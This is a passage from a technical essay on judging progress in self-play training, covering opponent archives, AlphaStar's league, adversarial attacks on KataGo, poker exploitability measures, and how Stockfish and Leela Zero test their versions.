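| Fixed, 5 internal units | 13.0 | 80.3% |
| Fixed, 10 internal units | 12.0 | 40.4% |
| Shrinking (evolution removes structure) | 23.2 | 57.3% |

The shrinking networks had by far the most levels, but their final strategies were only about as good as those the growing networks reached in 56 of their 500 generations. Their levels often came in quick bursts of tiny improvements. With growing networks, a one-level advantage meant winning about 50 more games than the opponent in a 288-game match. The number of levels is still somewhat informative, since it ranks the other four methods in the same order as their final strength does. But a developer who reports that a new version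 "beats all its predecessors" for the twentieth time hasn't shown how large any of those improvements were.

Bader-Natal and Pollack (2005), in *Metrics and Visualizations Sensitive to Coevolutionary Failures*, classify all three charts as "best-of-generation" approaches. None of the charts shows a lower-ranked member of the population whose strategy would beat the champion.

All three charts also normally use the history of a single run. Miconi and Channon showed how much this can miss by testing champions from two runs against opposing champions from outside their own contest, with a maximum score of 150. In one population, several champions had beaten every opponent in their own run, so those results could not distinguish between them. Two of them scored close to 150 against the outsiders, but others did much worse, including the champion from around generation 110.

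Records within each run also ranked the populations incorrectly. One population had champions with perfect records in its own run, while a population from the other run had none. Yet the second population did much better against outsiders, so the first population's perfect records had partly reflected weak opposition.

### Training against a hall of fame

Rosin and Belew proposed in 1997 that researchers keep the best individual of every generation in a "hall of fame" and test new individuals against it. Nolfi and Floreano tried this with their robots. Each robot still played ten opponents, but the researchers now drew them at random from all previous generations.

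Average scores in the master tournament now rose throughout the run and ended near the maximum. The robots used the same kinds of strategy as before but tended to refine one instead of switching between several. When Nolfi and Floreano matched the best robots from the two experiments, the hall-of-fame robots tended to do better, though by less than one would expect from the difference between the charts.

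Nolfi and Floreano then repeated both experiments with prey that had a wide-angle camera. Both species now made progress without a hall of fame. The two researchers had expected this, because prey that can see well can improve its current strategy without having to switch to another. Adding a hall of fame raised the master tournament scores further.

In direct contests, however, ordinary predators did better than hall-of-fame predators against both kinds of prey. Neither kind of prey was better overall, since each did better than the other against predators from its own experiment.

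Results varied a lot between runs, so this is only weak evidence that ordinary training was better. It is stronger evidence that a training method can clearly improve a system's record against past versions without producing a better player.

Nolfi and Floreano suggest that as a hall of fame grows, robots meet recent opponents less often and so face less pressure to counter the newest strategies. The hall of fame also changes what the chart measures, because robots that have trained on opponents from the whole history of a run have, in effect, practised for a test against that history.

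### Holding some opponents back

Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, designed an algorithm that filters out gains that hold against only a few opponents. It starts with 80 predators and 80 prey. It evolves ten of the predators for 100 generations against ten prey that it selects for being strong and having different weaknesses. It then tests the ten evolved predators and the 80 original ones against all 80 prey, and keeps the best 80 predators. A predator that has only adapted to its ten training opponents tends to do badly against the other 70 and drop out. The two species take turns evolving for 500 generations each.

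Simione and Nolfi ran this standard algorithm five times for 150,000 generations. For comparison, they ran the simplest version, in which robots evolve against all 80 opponents at once.

The predators became more capable over the run, but their average score against contemporary prey fell because the prey were improving too, so that score alone would have been misleading. On a scale where an immediate catch scores 1, predators from the last generation scored about 0.25 against contemporary prey but 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000.

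Simione and Nolfi found that, with the standard algorithm, predators kept improving against past opponents until generation 130,000, but against the final opponents only until generation 80,000. For prey, the figures were 140,000 and 120,000. The simplest algorithm produced neither kind of progress.

The two figures for predators come from different comparisons. Simione and Nolfi measured progress against past opponents by keeping the predators the same and changing the prey. Predators from generation 130,000 did significantly better against prey from generation 70,000 than against current prey. This shows that the prey had become harder to catch, but it doesn't show whether the predators had improved.

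Predators from different generations also faced the same final prey, which is a more direct test of the predators. Those from generation 80,000 did significantly better than those from generation 30,000, but even those from generation 140,000 weren't significantly better than those from generation 40,000. With only five runs, the test could easily have missed a modest improvement, so progress may have continued after generation 80,000.

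A developer can copy the second comparison by testing successive versions against one fixed set of strong opponents. But the final opponents don't exist until the end of the run, so the developer can only do this kind of check afterwards.

*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* compares four algorithms for the same kind of chase, with ten runs of each:

- Archive uses an ordinary hall of fame.
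- Maxsolve* limits the hall of fame to 25,000 opponents and removes ones that others consistently outperform.
- Archive* evolves ten populations that share one hall of fame.
- Generalist is a new version of Simione and Nolfi's algorithm, which holds opponents back and keeps no archive.

All four methods produced global progress in the long term, but only Generalist improved in every phase of the run. With the other three, later robots were sometimes worse than earlier ones, though more often better. For instance, the final robots from the ordinary hall of fame did steadily better against older opponents only across the four most recent of the ten earlier phases, and before that, older opponents weren't reliably easier to beat.

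When the best robots from all 40 runs competed against each other, Generalist's predators and prey outperformed those from the other three algorithms. Archive* beat Archive, which suggests that more varied opponents help. Maxsolve* and Archive performed about equally, so removing weak opponents from a hall of fame made little difference. None of the four algorithms trained robots only against current opponents, so the experiment doesn't show how much a hall of fame improves on doing so.

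Generalist's success without an archive suggests that past versions aren't essential. Its candidates had to do well against opponents not used in their latest round of training, and current opponents could test this as well as old ones could.

### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind also used populations of opponents with deep learning. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues note in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019) that one such population reached human level at Capture the Flag, a team mode of the video game Quake III Arena. For AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, DeepMind built a more elaborate system called a league. StarCraft II players build bases and armies while seeing only part of the map, and each plays one of three races with different units.

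The league had 12 agents in training at a time. All of them started from networks trained to imitate human players, and all regularly added frozen copies of themselves to the league as permanent opponents:

- **Main agents**, one per race, were the ones DeepMind wanted to make strong. They played 35% of their games as self-play and 50% against past players from the whole league. The other 15% were against exploiters that had troubled them and past main agents they could no longer beat.
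- **Main exploiters**, also one per race, looked for weaknesses in the current main agents. Each added a copy to the league once it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after a time limit, and then started again from the imitation network.
- **League exploiters**, two per race, looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat. They restarted only some of the time.

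Choosing past opponents uniformly would waste many games on players that an agent already beats every time. The league's default method gives each opponent a weight of (1 − x)^p, where x is the probability that the agent beats that opponent. A larger p concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. If p is 2 and an agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the hardest opponent gets 71% of the games and the easiest about 1%.

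The purpose is to make the agent beat every opponent, because an agent that only raises its average win rate can ignore a rare but effective counter. Under the spinning-top argument, a new strategy must also beat every opponent.

Vinyals and colleagues compared four ways of choosing opponents in a smaller experiment with one map, one race and no exploiters. They rated each method's agents against a separate set of test agents. They also recorded each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

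| Training opponents | Elo against test agents | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Half self-play, half prioritised past players | 1540 | 71% |
| Self-play only | 1519 | 46% |
| Prioritised past players only | 1273 | 70% |
| All past players equally | 1143 | 69% |

The two measures rank the methods differently. Self-play alone came a close second on Elo but last, by a wide margin, on lowest win rate against any past version. On average over training, its current agent lost to at least one past version more often than not, yet it was almost as strong against the test agents as the agent trained with the mixed method.

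The two methods that used only past players forgot no more than the mixed method, but their Elo ratings were about 270 and 400 points lower. An agent that learns slowly and forgets little can beat all its past versions and still be weak. The mixed method added past players to self-play, which removed most of the forgetting without lowering the rating.

Adding main exploiters to the league raised the main agents' rating further, from 1540 to 1693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1824. Part of that gain may come from practice against opponents similar to the test agents, which included 20 early league exploiters from AlphaStar's full training run.

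The full run lasted 44 days and produced almost 900 players. The main agents improved on several internal measures during the run. Their ratings rose steadily, and the main exploiters did worse against them over time. At each point in training, the Nash equilibrium of the league put most of its weight on recent players. One player entered the equilibrium on day 20 and dropped out five days later, when newer agents had completely overtaken it.

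Vinyals and colleagues also kept 17 validation agents out of the league. Each followed a particular strategy, such as an early rush or early flying units, and the main agents did better against them as training went on. The validation agents were not entirely independent of the league, because DeepMind trained them with the same methods and human data.

Games against people measured AlphaStar's progress outside its training league. It played anonymously on StarCraft's official matchmaking service at three stages of training. When it had been trained only to imitate humans, it ranked above 84% of players. After 27 days in the league, it was in the top 0.5%, and after 44 days it ranked above 99.8% and had reached the game's highest level with all three races.

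The trend in AlphaStar's internal ratings was real, but tests at three stages can't validate every step between them. Each test used only 30 to 60 games per race, enough to detect the large differences between these versions but not the difference between neighbouring checkpoints.

### A recent archive of checkpoints

In Ding's badminton experiments, from August 2026, the player faced mostly recent checkpoints for the first three million training steps. Ding then compared continuing this way with switching to a broader pool, in which 70% of the opponents came from across the archive, with newer ones more likely, and 10% were simple hand-written players. Over five runs, ratings levelled off at around three million steps with mostly recent opponents, and at five to six million with the broader pool.

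These ratings come from games between checkpoints. Like the hall-of-fame robots, a player trained on the broad pool had practised against opponents similar to those in the test. The result is good evidence that variety delayed the plateau in the ratings, but it can't show how much better the player would be against an unfamiliar opponent.

Each cell covers 200 rallies and has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so about 22 of the matrix's 435 results would fall outside their margins by chance alone. One surprising cell is therefore weak evidence of a cycle, but several neighbouring cells that are surprising in the same direction are more convincing. Ding bases the comparison of training methods on large differences that persist across many opponents.

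Ding also tested whether the six-million-step player still beat the three-million-step one when the simulator's settings changed. Neither player had any further training. Each result comes from 1,000 rallies.

| Setting | Later player's win rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 86.5% |
| 20% less air drag | 54.0% |
| 20% more air drag | 78.1% |
| Players 15% slower | 69.8% |
| Players 15% faster | 86.8% |
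| Reaction time 0.05 seconds longer | 60.3% |
| No random misses on very fast shots | 96.3% |

The later player won in every case, but its lead was about 320 Elo points with the original settings and only about 30 with less drag. Much of the original advantage seems to depend on details of how the shuttle flies, which a chart based on one set of conditions can't show.

An outside opponent would help measure progress, but even an available program may not provide a usable comparison. Ding decided against a match with a program from another badminton simulator because the two systems describe positions and shots differently, so the result would have depended partly on how well someone translated between them.

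### What a population leaves unmeasured

Population training mainly reduces forgetting. A system that keeps playing its old opponents has to keep beating them, so it is less likely to cycle through strategies already in the pool. But training against the archive also makes it less useful as a test. Miconi and Channon compare judging a creature by the opponents it evolved against to confusing training data with test data. If developers train on every past version, they need other opponents to measure progress, such as held-out opponents or those from separate runs.

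A matrix of strong checkpoints can also make a game look less cyclic than it is. In AlphaStar's league, the newer main agents consistently beat the older ones. Counting a win rate of at least 70% as a win, Vinyals and colleagues found only about 200 cycles of three among the main agents, but about three million cycles that included at least one exploiter.

Groups of three that include an exploiter are also more common, but that would explain the whole difference only if main agents made up about 4% of the league's players. Someone who saw just the main agents' results would have concluded that StarCraft was almost transitive, because only agents with a different goal found the counter-strategies.

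Even a system that does well against unfamiliar opponents can have a specific weakness. In *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, one of Generalist's champion predators was effective against most prey, but one prey champion could make it spin harmlessly on the spot by moving back and forth. A failure against one opponent barely changes an average over 40, but an opponent that knew about the weakness could exploit it every time.

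Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaStar's games against people didn't directly measure how easily someone could exploit it by playing it repeatedly. The opponents didn't know they were playing AlphaStar and had little chance to study it.

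## Training an opponent to find the newest version's weaknesses

A developer can look for such weaknesses directly by freezing the version under test and training a new opponent only to beat it. AlphaStar's exploiters worked this way, but they were used to improve the main agents, whereas here the purpose is measurement. Timbers and colleagues point out that, because the frozen version's behaviour is as fixed as the rules of the game, the best solution to the new opponent's learning problem is exactly a best response.

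Training usually stops short of a best response, so the trained opponent's win rate is a lower bound on how often the frozen version can be beaten. If the opponent wins 80% of its games, a best response would win at least 80% and possibly all of them. A score of 50% or less doesn't prove that the frozen version is exploitable, since a copy of it would do at least as well.

Past versions are a weaker test because none of them trained against the frozen newest version. In rock, paper, scissors, an opponent that trains against paper will soon try scissors, even if the archive of past versions contains only rock and paper.

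### The attack on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) applied the method to KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo is open-source and learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero.

Wang and colleagues trained an opponent, which they call an adversary, with a much smaller network than KataGo's. It played against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would not imitate KataGo. When it searched ahead, it queried KataGo's network to predict the replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. Because an untrained network would lose almost every game to a superhuman program, they started the adversary against early KataGo checkpoints, moved on to later ones as its win rate rose, and then let KataGo search more positions per move.

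The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary won by getting KataGo to pass while behind on points. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. After Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a hand-written rule against passing too early, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

They then repeated the training against the patched program and found a second weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones, then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often lowers the estimate only one move before the capture. Even someone who had played for a few months might see how to save the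 group.

The attack also worked on KataGo without the patch:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman when it searches more than 128 positions per move. Searching ten million takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last two win rates have margins of error of 11 or 12 percentage points, so the difference between them could be due to chance. But the adversary clearly won most of its games at both settings.

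Training this adversary took 14% as much computing as training KataGo, or about 2,200 days' work for one V100 graphics processor. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% as much computing as KataGo, won 94% of its games when the patched KataGo searched 4,096 positions.

The adversary is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public Go server it ranked at around 17 kyu, a novice's level. Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, which is a cycle of the kind Cebra and Strang described.

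Adversaries that beat KataGo's latest version also did well against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a much earlier one. A Go expert on the team suspected that this early version didn't detect the trap. It made many unnecessary defensive moves when far ahead, and some happened to save the group. The latest version is far stronger, so its win rate against the early one would not reveal that it had become more vulnerable to this attack.

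Matches against other self-play programs might not have revealed the problem either. Without any further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs. People have since used ring captures to beat both, along with the Go programs FineArt and Sai. Opponents from separate training runs are usually a better test than past versions, but programs that learn in similar ways can share a weakness and may all fail to exploit it.

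### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, changed its training so that 0.08% of self-play games started from positions in which a ring capture was under way. The original adversary's win rate fell steadily, and the adversary eventually lost all 50 games against a version that searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for about 1,150 more processor-days against the updated KataGo. It won 47% of 400 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing rings but in a slightly different way.

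Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this repair, along with two other defences, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. One defence alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary against KataGo and training KataGo against the adversary. The other used a different type of neural network. KataGo's convolutional network processes the board in small neighbourhoods and might therefore misjudge large rings, so Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

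They then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

| Program under attack | Positions it searched per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training cost, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
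| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The 91% result came from a new weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. All the other adversaries in the table captured rings of stones. Attacking the transformer program appears to take a lot of computing relative to the program's training, because that training was short and the adversary's total includes the training of the original adversary it started from. The additional training took less computing than the program's training.

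The win rates of 27% and 42% are too low to prove exploitability in the strict sense, but they still show a serious flaw, because a weak player should win almost no games against a superhuman program. Tseng and colleagues report that an amateur could almost always avoid the losing mistakes.

The nine-round defence tests whether a developer could solve the problem by collecting adversaries. The final version of KataGo beat every adversary from earlier rounds, usually losing only a few per cent of games. But the adversary that won 81% of its games had trained only against that final version. It started from an early network that didn't yet capture rings, and it found another way to capture them. An archive of adversaries is a harder test than an archive of ordinary checkpoints, but the program can learn to beat every adversary in it and still be vulnerable to a similar one.

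Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks don't cause the weakness. They suspect self-play, because a program may have little reason to explore unusual positions when its opponent is equally strong and judges positions the same way. They haven't shown this, and they also consider deep learning more generally a possible cause.

### Poker programs that win matches and can still lose heavily

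Go programs are too complex for anyone to calculate their exploitability exactly, but researchers can do so for programs that play two-player limit Texas hold'em, a full-sized version of poker with fixed bet sizes. The game has about 9 × 10^17 states, and visiting them all would take ten years even at three billion per second. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) grouped the states that look the same to a spectator who can't see the private cards, so that they could evaluate all the possible hands together. With this and other shortcuts, 72 processors could calculate a best response in just over a day.

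They applied the method to programs from a 2010 competition, in which Rockhopper ranked first. The results below are in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory opening bets) per game.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (knockout entry) | −3 | 135 |
| Hyperborean (total-winnings entry) | −1 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | 0 | 300 |
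| GS6 | −37 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

For comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 750, and a strong professional aims to win at least 50. Rockhopper was more than twice as exploitable as either Hyperborean entry, but neither could beat it. PULPO was the second most exploitable program in the table, and it won the event that rewarded total winnings against the whole field. Littlerock, however, came last on both measures.

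The University of Alberta's competition poker programs became consistently harder to exploit between 2007 and 2010, as the university's researchers solved larger and more detailed simplifications of poker. Within a single training run, however, the strategies kept improving in the simplified game, while their exploitability in the full game fell quickly at first and then rose slowly and steadily. A developer who compared checkpoints only in the simplified game would have kept training after the program had started to become easier to exploit in the full game.

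No-limit hold'em allows thousands of bet sizes and is far too large for this calculation. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) used a method called local best response, which needs less computation. It starts by treating all the frozen program's possible hands as equally likely. After each of the program's actions, it calculates how often the program would have acted that way with each hand and updates the probabilities. It then chooses the bet with the best expected result, on the simplifying assumption that nobody will bet again after the program replies.

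In each match between the top three programs at the 2016 competition, the winner gained less than 0.024 big blinds per hand. Lisý and Bowling tested the second- and third-placed programs and two older ones, and found that a best response would win more than 3.18 big blinds per hand against each. All four would therefore lose at least four times as much to their worst opponent as they would by folding every hand, a weakness that was not visible in the close match results.

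### When the attack fails

An attack can fail because the program is strong or because the attacker is weak. The poker program Slumbot lost 763 per hand to local best response when the attacker could choose from 56 bet sizes throughout the hand. It lost 3,763, nearly five times as much, when the attacker did not bet until the last two rounds. The restriction helped because local best response tends to bet too early, before it has learned enough about the opponent's cards.

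Lisý and Bowling also found a case in which the attack failed completely, against a program that distinguished every possible hand but had planned for only a few bet sizes. When limited to those sizes, local best response lost 536 per hand, although a true best response would have won 90. When allowed 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, local best response won 2,403.

Timbers and colleagues replaced these poker-specific rules with a learned network and a search like AlphaZero's, so that the method could attack programs in many games. They first tested it on players whose exploitability they could calculate. In small versions of the card game Goofspiel and the pursuit game Scotland Yard, it won between 94.9% and 99.9% of what a best response would win against approximate equilibrium strategies. This check makes a later failure to exploit a program more informative, but a method that works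 in a small game may still struggle in a large one.

Timbers and colleagues trained two AlphaZero-style Go programs that differed in how they learned to estimate the final result. One beat the other in about 77% of games, a lead of 207 Elo points. An opponent trained to exploit the stronger program won about 40% of games against it, while one trained to exploit the weaker program won about 20%. Timbers and colleagues conclude that the stronger program was more exploitable. That is possible, but both opponents did worse than a copy of the program they were attacking would have done, so the difference could reflect how well each opponent was trained.

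The attacks became much stronger when Timbers and colleagues started with a program that searched only one position per move and gradually increased this to 800. They report win rates of around 90%. For the same experiment, Wang and colleagues give win rates of 90% against a program without search and 65% against one searching 800 positions. By either account, the programs were far more exploitable than the earlier attacks had suggested.

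Some rounds of Tseng and colleagues' nine-round defence also looked successful at first. The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did relatively poorly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat. The ninth adversary then beat the version from every round, even with deep search. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the three earlier adversaries had got stuck in training, and that the versions of KataGo they faced had been no more robust than the final one.

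A failed attack shows only that a particular method didn't find a weakness with a given amount of effort. It is better evidence of strength when the same method has found known weaknesses in similar programs, when several attacks from different starting points have failed, and when further training has stopped improving the adversary. To compare two versions, a developer has to train a new adversary against each with similar effort. Reusing the old version's adversary mostly tests whether the new version has learned to beat that one opponent.

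### Average-case and worst-case strength

Someone who relies on ordinary win rates can accept these results and still say that KataGo improved enormously. The kind of ring the adversary exploits is normally very rare. If KataGo met the adversary in one game out of a thousand and lost every time, its average win rate would fall by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited either weakness before them. For a user who wants a strong practice partner, the gain in average strength matters far more than a weakness that almost no opponent exploits.

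Exploitability can also be too strict a measure of progress. In Go, a best response would probably beat both a beginner and KataGo nearly every time, so exploitability might barely distinguish between them. Tseng and colleagues therefore also consider how much computing an attack needs, whether deeper search corrects the program's mistakes, and whether a human would have avoided them. By some of these standards, the defences helped. One adversary won 81% of its games against the nine-round version at 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096. The original adversary had won 97% against the undefended KataGo at 4,096.

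A change can improve a program's worst-case strength and harm its average-case strength, or the reverse. The nine-round version was much better than the original KataGo against the adversaries it had trained on, but it lost 66% of its games to the original when both searched 4,096 positions, a deficit of about 115 Elo points. A developer would have rejected it or called it a great success depending on whether they looked only at wins over past versions or only at results against known adversaries.

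How much the worst case matters depends partly on what opponents can find out. Johanson and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone could win the full 135 from the least exploitable poker program without knowing its complete strategy in advance. Timbers and colleagues make a similar point about programs that an attacker can't play often enough to study.

But a weakness may stay rare only until people learn about it. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team studied the adversary's games and learned to capture rings without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a public Go server. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, and a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other players found new variations online, and KataGo's training later included some of them. Past versions of KataGo had never played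 this way, so its win rate against them did not show how it would do against people who did.

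## What the records of Go, chess and Dota programs show

KataGo had become far stronger against ordinary opponents before anyone found its weakness with rings of stones. Public records of other well-known programs also show how far their wins over past versions carried over to other players.

### Leela Zero and SAI

Leela Zero, like AlphaGo Zero, promoted a new network only if it beat the previous best one. In *SAI*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018) adapted Leela Zero to a 7×7 Go board, small enough for three ordinary computers to finish most training runs in under a week. In several runs, every round of training produced a network that clearly beat the previous best, and this continued until they ended the run, even after the style of play had stopped changing. When they matched non-consecutive networks, they easily found circles of three or more in which each network regularly beat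 the next, some by very large margins.

These networks had little left to learn, since 7×7 Go is simple enough for a program to play almost perfectly. The scoring may also have encouraged circles. White moves second and gets bonus points, called komi, to compensate. On this board 9 points is fair, but the runs used 9.5 to avoid draws, so White wins with correct play. Once a run played almost perfectly as White, its play as Black got worse at random, because training kept searching for a trick that would still beat White. A trick that worked only against the latest White could have been enough to get a network promoted.

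Morandin and colleagues addressed this problem with a fixed panel of 15 networks of varying strength, taken from earlier runs. Each new network played 100 games against every panel member. They combined the 15 win rates into a single score, using the weights that best separated one network from another. The weights ranged from 0.001 for very weak panel members to 0.62 for the strongest. The scores agreed well with ratings from full round robins and required far fewer games. Beating its predecessor doesn't raise a network's score, and the new networks hadn't trained against the panel, since it came from separate runs.

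On the full 19×19 board, Leela Zero's official ratings also compared each network only with the previous best, and they were inflated. But Morandin and colleagues report that tests against a fixed set of other opponents, and against much older networks, showed that the program was improving. They give no figures for the inflation or the improvement, and they think the circles were specific to the 7×7 board.

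In their next project, *SAI*, however, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) trained about 1,000 networks on a 9×9 board and again found rock-paper-scissors triples, more often among mature networks than early ones. This seems to conflict with the spinning-top hypothesis, which predicts fewer cycles among strong players. One explanation is that mature networks differ less in strength, so a difference in style can more easily decide a match.

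For these runs, the researchers dropped the panel because nobody else could compare results with it, and returned to Elo ratings with a better schedule of matches. Each network played those 1, 2, 3, 6, 8 and 12 generations away. Some also played a slowly changing panel or networks from a second training run, for a total of about 13,000 pairings. Even so, the ratings of the last networks looked inflated, possibly because they had mostly played weaker opponents. The newest version's rating is the least reliable because that version has no successors to play.

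Morandin and colleagues also used handicaps, which help when a win rate is too close to 100% to show how much stronger one player is. Three of their strongest networks won 97% of level games against a much weaker one. When they played White and gave up seven bonus points, the games were about even. Against outside opponents, SAI beat a professional on the 9×9 board, and it beat a player of professional level while giving up six extra points. These are only a few games, but they confirm that the runs produced a very strong player.

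### Stockfish

The chess program Stockfish is the strongest practical case for testing a program against its previous version. Its volunteer developers submit changes to Fishtest, which plays the changed version against the current one on donated computers.

Fishtest doesn't fix the number of games in advance. It uses a sequential test, which compares two hypotheses, for example that a change gains nothing and that it gains 5 Elo points. As results come in, the test calculates

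L = log(probability of these results if the gain is 5 / probability of these results if the gain is 0)

The change passes if L rises above an upper limit and fails if it drops below a lower one. If the developers accept a 5% risk of each kind of error, the limits are about +2.94 and −2.94. In a game without draws, a change that is really worth 5 points would need about 26,000 games on average to pass or fail, compared with the 400 games used in AlphaGo Zero's promotion test.

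According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, the system estimates unknown quantities from the games and sets its limits in "normalized" Elo, so that the length of a test doesn't depend on the opening positions or the share of draws. The test shows which hypothesis fits better, but Hammer points out in *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that it doesn't give the exact size of the gain. For changes that only tidy the code, developers can use limits such as −5 and 0 to test whether the program has become worse.

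A change that does not make Stockfish stronger still passes testing about one time in 20, and adding up the apparent gains of accepted changes would overstate the total improvement, as in any chained rating. Stockfish's developers therefore also run regression tests, in which the current version plays a long match against an old release. Since 2023 they have started these games only from unbalanced openings, because too many games from balanced openings were drawn.

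The best public check on the accumulated gains is a round robin described in *SF Progression since Fishtest inception*, a discussion on the chess-programming forum TalkChess. It matched 57 versions of Stockfish, with 100 games per pairing and 159,600 games in total. Ratings rose by 470 points from February 2013 to December 2016, or about 10 points a month. The versions ranked almost in date order, and most of the exceptions were within the margins of error. Two versions that seem to predate Fishtest were 19 and 32 points weaker than the last release before them.

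These ratings can also be compared with the gains that Stockfish's release notes announced from self-play:

| Release | Announced gain over the previous release | Gain in the round robin |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 6 | 50 | 67 |
| Stockfish 7 | about 60 | 80 |

The new releases' gains were larger against 50-odd other versions than against the previous release, which suggests they hadn't just learned to counter it. Different playing conditions could account for some of the difference.

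However, all 57 players were versions of Stockfish, so the round robin can't show how many of the points carried over to games against rival programs. One participant in the discussion noted that after those four years Stockfish was still sharing first place with two rivals, Komodo and Houdini. They had been improving too, so Stockfish could still have made a large real gain. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, it later pulled ahead of both in the Top Chess Engine Championship, an independent tournament for programs. Tournament wins confirm that Stockfish improved, but they don't measure by how much.

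Chess programmers generally expect self-play to exaggerate gains. A new version may learn to punish a mistake that its predecessor makes and other programs don't. But self-play can also understate gains, as CRoberson argued in 2018 in *Issue with self play testing*. He had taught his program, Ares, to recognize a type of attack on the king, and the new version gained 28 Elo points over the old one. He suspected that the real gain was about twice that, because the old version never attacked in this way and so never tested the new one's defence. In the same discussion, the developer of another program, Andscacs, reported that he tested every change against both his previous version and Stockfish, and that changes often helped against one and hurt against the other.

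These are programmers' impressions, and nobody in the discussion measured how large the exaggeration usually is. They may help explain why Stockfish's method works as well as it does. A Stockfish developer usually proposes a change because it should improve play in general, and the match only determines whether the change is accepted. A self-play learner adjusts all its parameters in response to its opponent's play, so it has many more ways to develop a strategy that works mainly against that opponent.

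### Leela Chess Zero and AlphaZero

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that learns by self-play, shows how a self-play rating can warn developers of a problem. Its rating began to fall with network 253 in spring 2018. Leela Chess Zero's *Large Elo fluctuations starting from ID253* (2018) gives the developers' diagnosis.

The developers first found a bug in the program's handling of the rule that allows a draw after 50 moves without progress. When they fixed it, the rating jumped for one round of training and then fell again. Lowering the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, helped for a few rounds before the decline resumed. The main cause was overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training examples instead of learning from them. Volunteers were generating about 21.6 million positions a day, but training used 307 million, so it used each position about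 14 times on average. The developers wanted to use each one about once. When they reduced the weight that training gave to predicting the result of each game, the rating immediately started to rise.

The falling rating was a sign of a real problem, but the developers also had to examine training statistics and the networks' evaluations of particular positions to find the cause. The next network did better after the first fix, which could have led them to conclude wrongly that the problem was solved.

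Silver and colleagues calculated AlphaZero's chess and shogi ratings from tournaments between its successive versions and an outside program, Stockfish for chess and Elmo for shogi. They allowed one second per move and fixed the outside program's rating at its published value. AlphaZero's rating passed Stockfish's after 300,000 of the 700,000 training steps and Elmo's after 110,000.

The matches that followed used one minute per move and confirmed that the finished program was stronger than both. Silver and colleagues also played 100-game matches against Stockfish from each of the 12 most common human openings, and AlphaZero won every match convincingly. These results matter because a program that has mostly played itself could be strong only in the openings it prefers. The evidence for Go is less direct because the fixed opponent, AlphaGo Lee, was an older DeepMind program.

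Testing against one outside opponent is enough to show that the curve didn't rise through cycles alone, but not to check the size of every gain along it. Ratings from different families of programs are also hard to combine. AlphaZero finished about 100 Elo points ahead of Stockfish 8. Stockfish's developers later announced that version 11 was 150 points stronger than the version that had lost that match. Subtraction would put Stockfish 11 ahead of AlphaZero by 50 points, but this estimate is unreliable because it combines a gain over an earlier version of the same program with a lead over an unrelated program. The match conditions may also have differed.

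### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five has the most detailed record of outside tests. It played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base, in a version limited to 17 characters. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes ten months of training in which the program played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against past ones.

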